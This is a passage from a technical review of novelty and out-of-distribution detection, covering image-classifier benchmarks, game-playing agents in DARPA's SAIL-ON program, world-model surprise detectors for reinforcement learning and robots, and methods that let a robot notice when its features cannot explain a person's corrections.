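Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test whether classifiers detect new categories, separately from other changes in the images. One part uses photographs of 200 bird species, labeled for 312 visual attributes such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The network learns 100 of the species. The benchmark sorts the other 100 by how many attributes they share with a known species, and the most similar ones are the hardest to detect as new. Other parts use car models, aircraft models and ImageNet categories.

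With the improved baseline, the AUROC for birds was 0.883 on the easy species and 0.793 on the harder ones. For aircraft it was 0.907 and 0.823, and for ImageNet 0.787 and 0.728. Similarity to the known categories mattered much more than the number of unknown ones. Going from 1,000 unknown ImageNet categories to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the drop from the easy categories to the harder ones.

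Progress on these fine distinctions has been slow. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reported gains of one to two percentage points. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that train a network to form compact, well-separated groups of features. The best AUROCs on the hard unknowns were about 0.73 for birds, 0.78 for aircraft and 0.82 for cars, compared with 0.68, 0.75 and 0.80 for an ordinary classifier in the same setup. The bird and aircraft results are lower than those from 2021, but the networks had different initial training, and the best one identified only 77% of known birds correctly, against 86% for the network used by Vaze and colleagues. Detection is still worse when classification is worse. An AUROC of 0.73 means that about one time in four, the detector rates a random bird of a known species as more novel than a random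 bird of an unknown one.

### Ambiguous, atypical or new

Li and colleagues argue that better confidence or distance scores will not solve the problem of detecting inputs from new categories. Confidence measures whether an input is ambiguous between known categories, and distance measures whether its features are atypical. An input from a new category may be neither ambiguous nor atypical, so both scores can miss it.

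In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then shown pictures of dogs. It hadn't needed features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from vehicles, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on automobiles and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

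These networks were small and were trained on very few categories. Li and colleagues ran a broader test on 14 models that classify images into the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. The novel images showed objects from other ImageNet categories (ImageNet-OOD), close-ups of textures, and nature. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the average FPR@95 was 66.5%, so the detectors misclassified about two-thirds of the novel images as familiar. The average was also above 60% for the highest raw score, for energy, and for entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. On striped textures, all of these scores did little better than chance.

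Detectors also mistook familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that each have their own category, so a network can reasonably be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

### Information that detectors fail to use

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error in detecting novel images comes from information missing from the network's features and how much comes from detectors not using the information that is there. They trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on features of both familiar and novel images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because the novel images would no longer be novel. The oracle's mistakes suggest missing information, while any further mistakes by the detector suggest information it isn't using.

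Li and colleagues found both problems. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. The Mahalanobis detector also did much worse than it could have. When they used the novel images to choose a smaller set of feature directions for it, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. For the transformers, a newer type of network, this closed nearly all of the gap with the oracle. However, the best directions were different for each kind of novelty. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and nature photographs.

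Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings across seven collections of images, documents and text. A classifier trained with labels for the novel inputs had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels did as well. The gap was sometimes small. But on messages from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the trained classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

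Balachandran's work began with a mistake in a benchmark. A detector for unfamiliar types of document had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because it correctly treated the "novel" category, memos, as familiar. The network had trained on memos, and the data that defined what was familiar also included them. After Balachandran removed memos from both sets and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. Even when the right answers are supposed to be known, someone has to check that the novel category was absent from training. Balachandran also tested 24 standard pairs of collections for this mistake. The test flagged only one pair, which was so similar that Balachandran had expected a false alarm.

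### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues tested the main proposals for fixing these detectors, including combining confidence with distance, which seems promising if the two fail on different inputs. They tried adding the two scores and using ViM, an established method that combines them. The sum helped some models with textures, but neither method was consistently better than its components on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. If the network gives a dog the features of a cat, both scores will be wrong, because the network computes them from those features.

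Another approach, outlier exposure, gives the network examples of outsiders during training and penalizes it for being confident about them:

loss = error on familiar images + α × penalty for unequal probabilities on outliers

The weight α sets how much the second part matters. Li and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of object this way, using images from other categories as outliers. Detection improved on most of the collections with new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network's accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed also fell by more than 10%, so rewarding doubt made it worse at labeling inputs that its categories still fit.

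Li and colleagues tested an added "other" category by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. An ensemble method trains several networks and measures how much their predictions differ, while a Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights of one network. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though new categories remain just as possible. They tested a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, training only its final layer. With more training data, it became worse at detecting novel inputs and behaved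 more like an ordinary classifier, which does not estimate epistemic uncertainty.

The argument applies best to simple models like this one. A flexible network could have many possible settings that agree on all familiar images but disagree about airplanes, and collecting more images of cats and dogs wouldn't remove that disagreement. But the members of an ensemble won't necessarily disagree about an airplane. If they all learned that pointed shapes indicate cats, they may all label it "cat" with high confidence.

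Larger models trained on more data did help. With the highest raw score as the detector, the FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 85% for the small network ResNet-18 to 45% for the largest model, the transformer ViT-G/14, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. Even for that model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below 1. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but that is true only for a fixed set of features and a linear oracle. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. An AUROC near 0.95 would also be very good for this benchmark. The larger practical problem is that the best detector still did much worse than the oracle.

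### Why modeling familiar images is not enough

A generative model seems to avoid the whole difficulty. It learns the probability density p(x) of familiar images, which is high where such images are common, so a detector could flag any image with a low density. Li and colleagues object that this measures the wrong quantity. Let q(x) be the density of novel images and π their share of all inputs. Bayes' rule gives:

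probability that x is novel = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

How likely an image is to be novel depends on the ratio of q(x), its probability density among novel images, to p(x), its density among familiar ones. An image that is rare among familiar images but even rarer among novel ones is probably familiar. Changing the units in which the data are recorded can change p(x) but not the ratio.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one variable. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and novel inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so both get the same novelty score, although 2 is much more likely to be novel. Its AUROC works out to about 0.86. A wrong model centered far to the left gives higher novelty scores to inputs farther to the right, which is the best possible ranking here,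 and has an AUROC of about 0.92. The wrong model therefore detects novel inputs better, but choosing it requires knowing that they lie to the right.

The same thing happened with real features. The Mahalanobis method is in effect a generative model in which each category forms a cloud whose shape is given by Σ. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced Σ with a matrix that weights all directions equally, the model fit the familiar images less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, failed badly on textures. It had never trained on them but often reconstructed them accurately from noisy versions, so its reconstruction error did not distinguish them from familiar images.

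Density also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks how common each breed is would rate every dog as about 100 times more novel than any cat, although both are familiar animals. Whether breed should count depends on whether the user wants to detect new species or new breeds, which can't be determined from the training images.

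### How far the critique reaches

Li and colleagues are right that low confidence or a large distance doesn't mean that an input belongs to a new category. But these scores can still be indirect evidence, and the correlation found by Vaze and colleagues suggests that they often are. The network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks is close to the worst case. A network that must distinguish 1,000 categories needs many more features, some of which also help with categories it wasn't trained on.

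Some of the reported failures also involve inputs that a user would not want flagged. Li and colleagues studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The detectors they tested on it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions as familiar. This counts as a mistake in out-of-distribution detection, but it may be correct for detecting ontology failure, because the pairs have the same three labels and the model's categories still fit.

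Detectors can do better if they have more than the original training data. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, also give the learner unlabeled inputs from the place where the classifier will be used. Their method looks for a rule that flags some of these new inputs but almost none of the old ones. They prove that this can identify a new category even when the mix of familiar inputs has changed, for example if photographs of shops and workplaces now show different types of room and some mountain scenes have appeared. The proof requires that some rule available to the learner separates the new category perfectly, and that the familiar inputs stay within the range covered in training. In experiments on images and product reviews, the method did better than existing ones, including when the new category was rare. It avoids the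 main objection of Li and colleagues because the learner can use samples of the new category to find out which features matter, but it doesn't help with the first example of a new category.

The strongest argument for ordinary detectors is that they work better after broad pretraining, in which a network first learns from a very large and varied dataset. Li and colleagues accept that this generally helps. Across 54 models, they found that detection and accuracy improved almost together until accuracy reached about 75%, after which detection depended more on the pretraining data. The best results on ImageNet-OOD came from models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes the supposedly novel categories. Vaze and colleagues had noticed the same overlap in a transformer that did better than its accuracy predicted.

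A network pretrained on many categories and then trained to output only a few still has features that distinguish many more things, so it can detect that an image belongs to none of its output categories. This is useful because most deployed classifiers use far fewer categories than their pretraining covered. But it is little evidence that the network can detect objects that were also absent from pretraining. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on photographs from a collection of 10,000 categories and 2.7 million images. Starting from a pretrained network usually produces a better detector, but withholding a category from the final training then no longer tests the detector on something the network has never seen.

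## Experiments on game-playing agents whose world changes

An agent in a game can check its predictions almost immediately, without human labels. For example, it can predict that turning a key will open a door, turn the key, and observe whether the door opens. A classifier that labels an airplane "cat" usually gets no such feedback. After a failed prediction, the agent can also gather more evidence by trying the key again or trying another one. If the rules of the game have changed, its predictions will keep failing.

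### Hiding the change from the designers

From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a program called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which tested how well agents use this evidence. Holder and colleagues explain that in earlier research the same people had often designed both the agent and its tests, so the novelties were not truly unanticipated.

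DARPA therefore chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, and put a firewall between the two groups. The evaluators wrote programs that generated novelties in Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and other settings, including image recognition, and kept them secret from the agents' designers. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these settings and in a military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with changes to chess:

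| Type | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act on their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other actors | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other actors behave | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | Capturing a piece also costs the agent a piece |
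| Environment | Conditions that apply to everything | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What counts as success | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| Events | Changes that no actor directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Only some of these changes cause ontology failures. A chess program can represent a rook on a bishop's square without any new concept, but a program that stores the board as eight columns cannot represent a ninth. An agent's overall detection rate includes both kinds of change.

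Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe how a trial works. The agent plays a series of ordinary games. At a point it doesn't know, the change takes effect and stays in effect. After every game, the agent gives a probability that something has changed, and any probability above its chosen threshold counts as a flag. The evaluators reset the agent after each trial so that it can't carry over what it learned. SAIL-ON scored detection with three numbers:

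- Correctly detected trials: the share of trials in which the agent raises a flag after the change and none before it.
- Delay: the average number of changed games before the first flag, counting only correctly detected trials.
- False positives: the share of trials with at least one flag before the change.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In a trial with 10 normal games and 90 changed ones, an agent that flags every game is right 90% of the time, but its score for correctly detected trials is zero. Detection delay can also be misleading, because an agent that detects only the most obvious changes may have a very short delay.

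Most agents' scores on Pinto and colleagues' measures depend on how many normal games a trial contains. Pinto and colleagues describe the measures as independent of this number, which is true of the formulas. But an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game gets through 10 normal games without one about 90% of the time, and through 50 only about 61% of the time. Pinto and colleagues also assume the agents know that each trial contains exactly one change. Such an agent can report a change on weaker evidence than a deployed system should, because a deployed system may go months without encountering one.

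### Winning without noticing

Holder and colleagues report that an agent's recovery after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents kept playing well because their methods didn't rely on the details that had changed.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for a Monopoly agent showing that the ability to detect a change can differ widely from the ability to play well after it. An independent team ran trials of 100 games against three opponents and introduced a change during one of the games. The agent won 76% of its games without a change. After one group of changes it won 82%, although it detected them with only 32% accuracy. It detected a second group with 48% accuracy but won only 29% of its games after them. A rival agent with a detection accuracy of at most 24% won 43%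 after the second group.

Over all nine groups of changes, the correlation between the agent's detection accuracy and its win rate works out to about 0.17. Nine data points can't establish much, and win rates also depend on whether a change makes the game easier. But the result fits what Holder and colleagues found across the program. If agents can win without noticing a change, rewarding them for winning does little to train them to notice. Good play after a change also can't confirm that the agent was right to flag it.

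The teams also developed methods for characterizing a novelty, which meant describing it in terms of the eight types. This did not significantly help agents adapt, possibly because the types are so broad. The label "interactions", for example, doesn't identify which captures a chess program should avoid.

Holder and colleagues also mention two remaining problems. Hiding the novelties makes it hard for peer reviewers to verify results, though they consider it essential. The same precaution would be useful for checking a system's reports about its own failures. There is also no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because it depends on the agent, so detection rates from different games are hard to compare.

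### Comparing what the model expected with what it sees

Many of the SAIL-ON agents used planners with explicit models of the game. Other researchers have looked for signs of novelty in models that agents learn for themselves. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, created tests by changing the dynamics of common reinforcement learning environments. They also built a detector called a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which predicts the next value of each observed quantity and measures the error. A procedure called CUSUM then adds up errors that are larger than usual:

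running total = max(0, previous total + error − usual error − drift)

The detector raises a flag when the total passes a threshold. The drift term makes it ignore small deviations. Designers must choose both the drift and the threshold, and good values vary between environments.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, propose a method that needs neither. They use DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. At each step, the world model produces a probability distribution over compact descriptions of the current situation. It normally computes this from a summary of the history so far and the current screen image. Zollicoffer and colleagues also compute it with one or both inputs missing, which gives four distributions:

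- Full: from the history and the image.
- History-only: from the history without the image.
- Image-only: from the image without the history.
- Blank: from neither.

Let D stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that de Blanc used to compare models. The agent treats a situation as familiar as long as

D(full, history-only) ≤ D(full, blank) − D(full, image-only)

The left side is the model's surprise, or how much the image changes the description the model predicted from the history. On the right, D(full, blank) measures how far a guess based on no information is from the full description, and D(full, image-only) measures how far off a guess based only on the image is. Their difference is how much the image improves on a blank guess.

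Some invented numbers show how a novelty reverses the inequality. In a familiar room, suppose the surprise is 1, D(full, blank) is 10 and D(full, image-only) is 4. The right side is 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than the surprise, so the agent raises no flag. Then the door disappears. The model still predicts a door from the history, so surprise rises to 9. The model has never encountered a room like this, so D(full, image-only) rises to 8. D(full, blank) stays at 10, so the right side falls to 2. The surprise is now larger, and the agent raises a flag.

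The right side also has a simpler form. The terms that depend only on the full distribution cancel, which leaves

average of log(image-only probability / blank probability)

with the average taken over the full distribution. If the image alone misleads the model more than having no information would, this average is negative. Surprise can never be negative, so the inequality fails and the agent always raises a flag.

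Training penalizes the world model for surprise, so the left side shrinks and the inequality holds in situations that the agent meets often. Early in training in a small grid world, the model was so poor that the method flagged everything. As the model learned, surprise fell below the right side and stayed there.

The right side works as a threshold that the model computes anew for each image, so nobody has to tune one. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider this essential because choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large the unforeseen changes will be. Their reason is only partly true, because a designer can set a threshold from familiar data alone, as in FPR@95.

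Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality could fail even when nothing is novel, because Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. But the method has an advantage for anyone worried that a system will raise flags for their own sake, because the signal is a by-product of learning to predict and nothing in training rewards the agent for raising a flag.

### False alarms and delays

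Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in MiniGrid, which has small rooms with keys, doors and lava, in Atari games, and in DeepMind Control, which simulates walking robots and balancing poles. They then changed the environments and let the agents continue without retraining. In MiniGrid, a door might stop opening even with the right key. In the Atari game Freeway, the cars became invisible but kept moving. In DeepMind Control, a walking figure's thighs suddenly grew longer.

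The new method had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate was 52% in MiniGrid and averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in DeepMind Control, even though Zollicoffer and colleagues had tuned its settings for each environment.

In Atari, the new method was also faster in all 12 tests. When the two boxers in Boxing swapped appearances, it detected the change almost immediately, while RIQN took an average of 509 steps. When one of the agent's arms stopped working, the new method took 53 steps and RIQN took 348. Results in MiniGrid were closer. Both methods usually detected changes within a step, but RIQN took about six steps to detect that something was moving the agent to random places.

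In DeepMind Control, the new method was faster in only 12 of 24 tests, but RIQN's short delays may not mean much. When the joints of the pole-balancing robot became much stiffer, RIQN raised a flag after 1.7 steps on average, compared with 25 for the new method. However, its AUROC for this change was only 0.52, and its false-alarm rate on the unchanged task was as high as 68%. A detector that flagged 68% of steps at random would raise its first flag after about 1.5 steps on average, whether or not the task had changed.

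No method detected certain changes. When the joints of a four-legged robot became stiffer, the new method's AUROC was about 0.51 and the alternatives did no better. The change altered the physics, but apparently not in a way that was noticeable in the images the agent received.

The agent's uncertainty about which action to take was of little use for detecting that the world had changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the entropy of the agent's action probabilities was only weakly related to the world model's surprise, so an agent could choose actions confidently in a world that no longer matched its model.

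The comparison with RIQN may make the new method look better than it is, because Zollicoffer and colleagues did not include PEDM, a detector that uses an ensemble of models to predict what will happen next. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already found that PEDM tied with RIQN on Danesh and Fern's tests and did better on almost all of a newer set with altered dynamics. The paper also criticizes detectors that judge each step separately and ignore the history of anomaly scores, which is a fair criticism of the new method.

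Results also depend on the kind of change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. For a stuck control, the best detector was one that measures how common each state is. PEDM did best when the dynamics changed, but with a trade-off in response speed.

### New to the agent, but not to the world

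An agent's world model is trained only on what the agent encounters, and an agent with a good policy never sees most of its environment. In MiniGrid, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent to walk from the left side of a room, through a door, to a goal on the right. They then disabled the goal, so the agent wandered after reaching it and saw the door from behind for the first time. The detection method flagged the view of the door, although the change was to the goal.

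For this test, they counted only interactions with the false goal as novel, and the method's accuracy was 0.49. When they trained another agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. They note that the original flags were technically correct, because the first agent had never learned about that view. Whether those flags were mistakes depends on whether novelty means a change in the world or a gap in the agent's experience. An operator would probably want to know which of the two caused a flag, but the surprise score doesn't distinguish between them.

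More exploration during training would reduce these gaps, but designers have to guess where to send the agent. Zollicoffer and colleagues could fix this gap because they had already seen what went wrong.

### When the same rule fails twice

An agent can identify what has failed in its world model if the model is made of explicit rules. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes an agent called WorldCloner, which combines a neural network policy with rules learned from experience. Each rule specifies a range of situations, an action, and the effect of that action. For example, one rule might be that when the agent is in front of a locked door and has the yellow key, the "unlock" action unlocks the door.

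Once the agent has trained, it stops learning and checks its predictions. It raises a flag in either of two cases:

1. The same rule fails twice in a row.
2. The agent keeps returning to the same state and its predictions there fail more than two times in a row.

Balloch chose two after trying several values, as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes.

Suppose someone changes the lock so that only the blue key works. The agent tries the yellow key and nothing happens. It replaces the rule about the yellow key with one in which the action has no effect, and starts learning again. It also practices inside its revised model, where the old plan fails, so it becomes more likely to explore and find the blue key. This signal is much more specific than a rise in surprise, because the agent can identify the rule that stopped working and keep the others.

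The method suits Balloch's grid worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If results varied by chance, two failures would be much weaker evidence that the world had changed. A lock that sticks one time in five will fail twice in a row one time in 25, so an agent that used it often would raise many false alarms. Balloch suggests that rules could store a probability for each effect, but the agent would then need a statistical test to decide when failures had become too frequent.

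WorldCloner's rules also use variables supplied by MiniGrid, such as an object's type, color and position. If a door opened only for heavy keys, the agent could notice that its rules were failing and learn which individual keys worked, but it would have no variable for weight with which to represent the reason.

Balloch measured recovery rather than the accuracy of the flags. After the lock changed, WorldCloner needed about 980,000 steps to adapt, compared with 530,000 for DreamerV2 and 2.25 million for PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model. When lava that had been safe became deadly, WorldCloner and DreamerV2 each needed slightly more than a million steps. Each figure averages three runs, so small differences mean little. Recovery can take this long even when the agent could notice the failure after two attempts.

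### What a robot should do with surprise

Working with robots adds noise, wear and physical danger. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) had the newer world model DreamerV3 predict the next 16 steps and compared the predictions with what happened. The error rose when they increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure and when they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick.

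Even a clear rise in prediction error can be hard to turn into an alarm. In a simulation by Domberg and Schildbach, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it in place. The arm's average prediction error was about 0.4 while it held the ball, and rose to about 1.0 when they tripled the gear ratio of its elbow. But the error had briefly reached about 1.5 during the normal pickup, so any fixed threshold low enough to detect the fault would also have raised a false alarm then.

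In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), Domberg and Schildbach describe a system that tracks prediction errors for both observations and reward, and starts retraining when either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. When they moved a policy from simulation to a real model car, observation error rose sharply and the car began to crash. Its behavior then took about eight minutes of driving to stabilize.

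They next put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. Reward fell by about 20% as the car slipped and spun in corners, but the average observation error barely changed. The error for one variable, the car's turning rate, did peak clearly. Averaging hides a change in a single variable. If a robot tracks 20 variables with equal errors and one error becomes five times larger, the average rises by only 20%. Checking each variable separately would help, but would also create more chances for false alarms.

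Reward error provides another warning, though it may come late. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoided using reward because an agent may be unable to recover from a dangerous situation by the time reward falls. A full-sized car can't spin several times while it gathers evidence, as a model car can.

An unexpected observation may also come from a faulty sensor, in which case the agent should ignore it rather than adapt to it. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. An agent with several sensors uses the combination that gives the least surprise. An agent with one sensor rejects an image if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, and acts on its world model's prediction instead. This approach made simulated cars more reliable when glare, random noise or blocked views affected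 their sensors.

The same policy could be disastrous in an ontology failure. If an unfamiliar object appeared in the road, the agent might reject the image and keep driving according to a model that doesn't contain the object. Zollicoffer and colleagues list new classes of objects among the things that can disturb an agent, but their driving experiments tested sensor corruption. In the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked. The size of the surprise alone can't distinguish a corrupted sensor from a new kind of object, but agreement between sensors might help, since glare may affect a camera but not a laser scanner, while a real object should affect both.

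A planner can also use novelty scores before it acts. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, on the same data as a robot's world model. It reconstructs unfamiliar states poorly, so they added its error to the cost of each plan:

cost = distance from the goal + w × total reconstruction error along the way

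The planner then prefers plans that stay close to situations the world model was trained on. In simulations, this reduced the final distance from the goal by 7% for a pile of particles, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, using the best weight w for that task. With a smaller weight, the planner did worse on the particle task than it did without the novelty term.

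Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method biases the planner against unseen states. This may be sensible for a robot with a poor world model, but an agent penalized for novelty has a reason to stay where its predictions are reliable, so it may never discover that its concepts fail elsewhere. Its novelty score would then be low because it had avoided surprises, even if its ontology didn't fit the world.

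Two systems try to predict failure at the robot's task instead of measuring surprise. *Foresight* (2026) trains a detector on a world model's internal predictions, using recordings labeled only as successes or failures. *FARM* (2026) leaves a pretrained world model unchanged and trains a small readout with 33,985 parameters to find signs of failure in its internal states. A failure prediction could be more useful to an operator than a surprise score, because many surprises are harmless. But a robot can fail at a task even when its concepts fit it, and a detector trained on past failures may miss new kinds of failure.

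### Changes that leave every prediction correct

An agent can't notice a failed prediction if it never makes the prediction. Balloch tested this with a maze in which deadly lava blocked a shortcut. After training, the lava became harmless. DreamerV2 hadn't found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps, because the long way around still worked and it never touched the lava. Its world model was wrong about lava, but its predictions along the old route stayed correct. WorldCloner and PPO eventually found the shortcut through small variations in their behavior, though both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

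In this case the agent lost only some time. But it would also fail to notice a hazard that developed away from its usual route until something forced it to change course. Exploration could reveal the hazard earlier, but exploring can itself be dangerous, for example if the agent steps into lava to check whether it is still deadly.

The meaning of a situation can also change while everything in it behaves as before. In the chess example where a player must capture one of each type of piece to win, the pieces still move as usual. A world model that predicts only how each move changes the board would therefore make no errors. A model that also predicts reward could make errors that reveal the change, but perhaps only after a game ended unexpectedly. If the agent receives no reward after training, it lacks even that evidence.

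Domberg and Schildbach argue that a robot can use prediction error to detect that a situation is abnormal, but not to work out what the situation means for its task. For example, a household robot may predict exactly where a cup will land but have no variable for why its owner wants the cup there, so it has to get that information from the owner.

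## Experiments on robots that cannot explain what a person wants

A household robot can learn what its owner wants by recording how the owner does a task, or by registering a push on its arm. To interpret either, the robot usually relies on a fixed list of features, such as a cup's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the results to get the cost of a motion:

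cost = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The robot prefers motions with a low cost, so learning what the owner wants means finding the right weights. Each combination of weights is a hypothesis about the owner's objective, and together they form the robot's hypothesis space. If the owner cares about something that isn't on the list, every hypothesis is wrong. This differs from an ontological crisis, in which a goal loses its meaning when the agent changes its model, because this robot could never represent the goal.

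*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm holding a cup away from her body. The robot's features include distance to the table but not distance to people. Her push also brings the arm closer to the table, so a standard learner concludes that she wants the cup kept low. Giving the robot a full probability distribution over the feature weights doesn't solve this, because the distribution describes which hypothesis is most likely if one of them is right, which is label uncertainty applied to goals.

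### Estimating how well any objective fits

To infer a person's objective, a robot needs a model of how people act on their wishes. A common model treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose low-cost actions but make mistakes:

probability of an action = e^(−β × its cost) / sum of e^(−β × cost) over all possible actions

The parameter β sets how consistently the person picks lower-cost actions. With two possible actions that have costs of 1 and 2, the person picks the lower-cost one 50% of the time if β is 0, 73% if β is 1, and over 99% if β is 5.

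Researchers normally fix β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot estimate β from the person's input, and they call it the robot's "situational confidence". If a combination of weights makes the input look like a sensible choice, β is high for that combination. If the input looks like a poor choice under every combination, β is low for all of them. The robot can raise a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold for every combination.

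A formula determines β, so the robot isn't rewarded for raising this flag. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then stop and ask for clarification when it is working with a person, or dismiss the input and carry on when it is doing a task by itself. Dismissing the input seems risky if the person is pushing the robot's arm away from her body.

### Two pushes in numbers

Estimating β and the weights together takes too long while a person is pushing, so the robot uses a shortcut. It calculates how the push changed the features it knows about, and then finds the weakest push that would have changed them by the same amount. In the 2018 version:

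β = k / (2 × (strength of the actual push² − strength of the weakest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary. A large difference means that the person used much more effort than the known features alone would require, so they probably wanted something else.

Suppose that pushes have two dimensions, down and sideways, and that the robot's only feature is distance to the table. One person wants the cup lower and pushes down with a strength of 3, drifting sideways by 1. The squared strength is 9 + 1 = 10. A push straight down would have had the same effect on the feature with a squared strength of only 9, so β is 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1.

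Another person wants the arm farther from her body and pushes it sideways with a strength of 5 and down with a strength of 1. The squared strength of her push is 26, but a downward push of 1, whose squared strength is 1, would have had the same effect on the distance to the table. The difference is 25, so this time β is 2 / (2 × 25), or 0.04.

The robot then converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes for which the researchers know the answer. Suppose this gives 90% for the first push and 10% for the second. In simplified form, the robot updates its weight as follows:

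change in weight = learning rate × probability that known features explain the push × change in the feature

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and two pushes lower the cup, the first by 3 units and the second by 1 unit. The weight on staying close to the table rises by 0.27 after the first push and by 0.01 after the second. A standard learner, which assumes that its features explain every push, would raise it by 0.3 and 0.1. The full rule also depends on how much the feature changes.

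### Tests with a seven-joint arm

For full demonstrations, the robot has time to compare many hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues (2020) used 19 combinations of weights for three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. They tested each combination with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Twelve people guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to the table, past the laptop.

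When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which none of the robot's features covered, its confidence in every objective was low. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence further.

In another test, the arm's start and end points stayed the same but the participants were in a different position, and the method failed for some of them. Participants were again keeping the cup away from their bodies, but some took a route that also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that they cared about the laptop. Its confidence stayed low for those whose route ignored the laptop.

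In a separate test, 12 more people each pushed the moving arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues recorded the pushes and later ran the inference with different features removed from the robot's list, so they knew for every push whether the list included the feature the person was correcting. On average, β was significantly higher when it did (p = 0.0017) and was close to zero when it didn't. A difference in averages doesn't show how many false alarms a threshold would cause. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also noticeably changed the features still on the list, so a standard learner would have drawn false conclusions from them.

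Both papers report the same user study, in which 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the new method and a standard learner with a fixed β.

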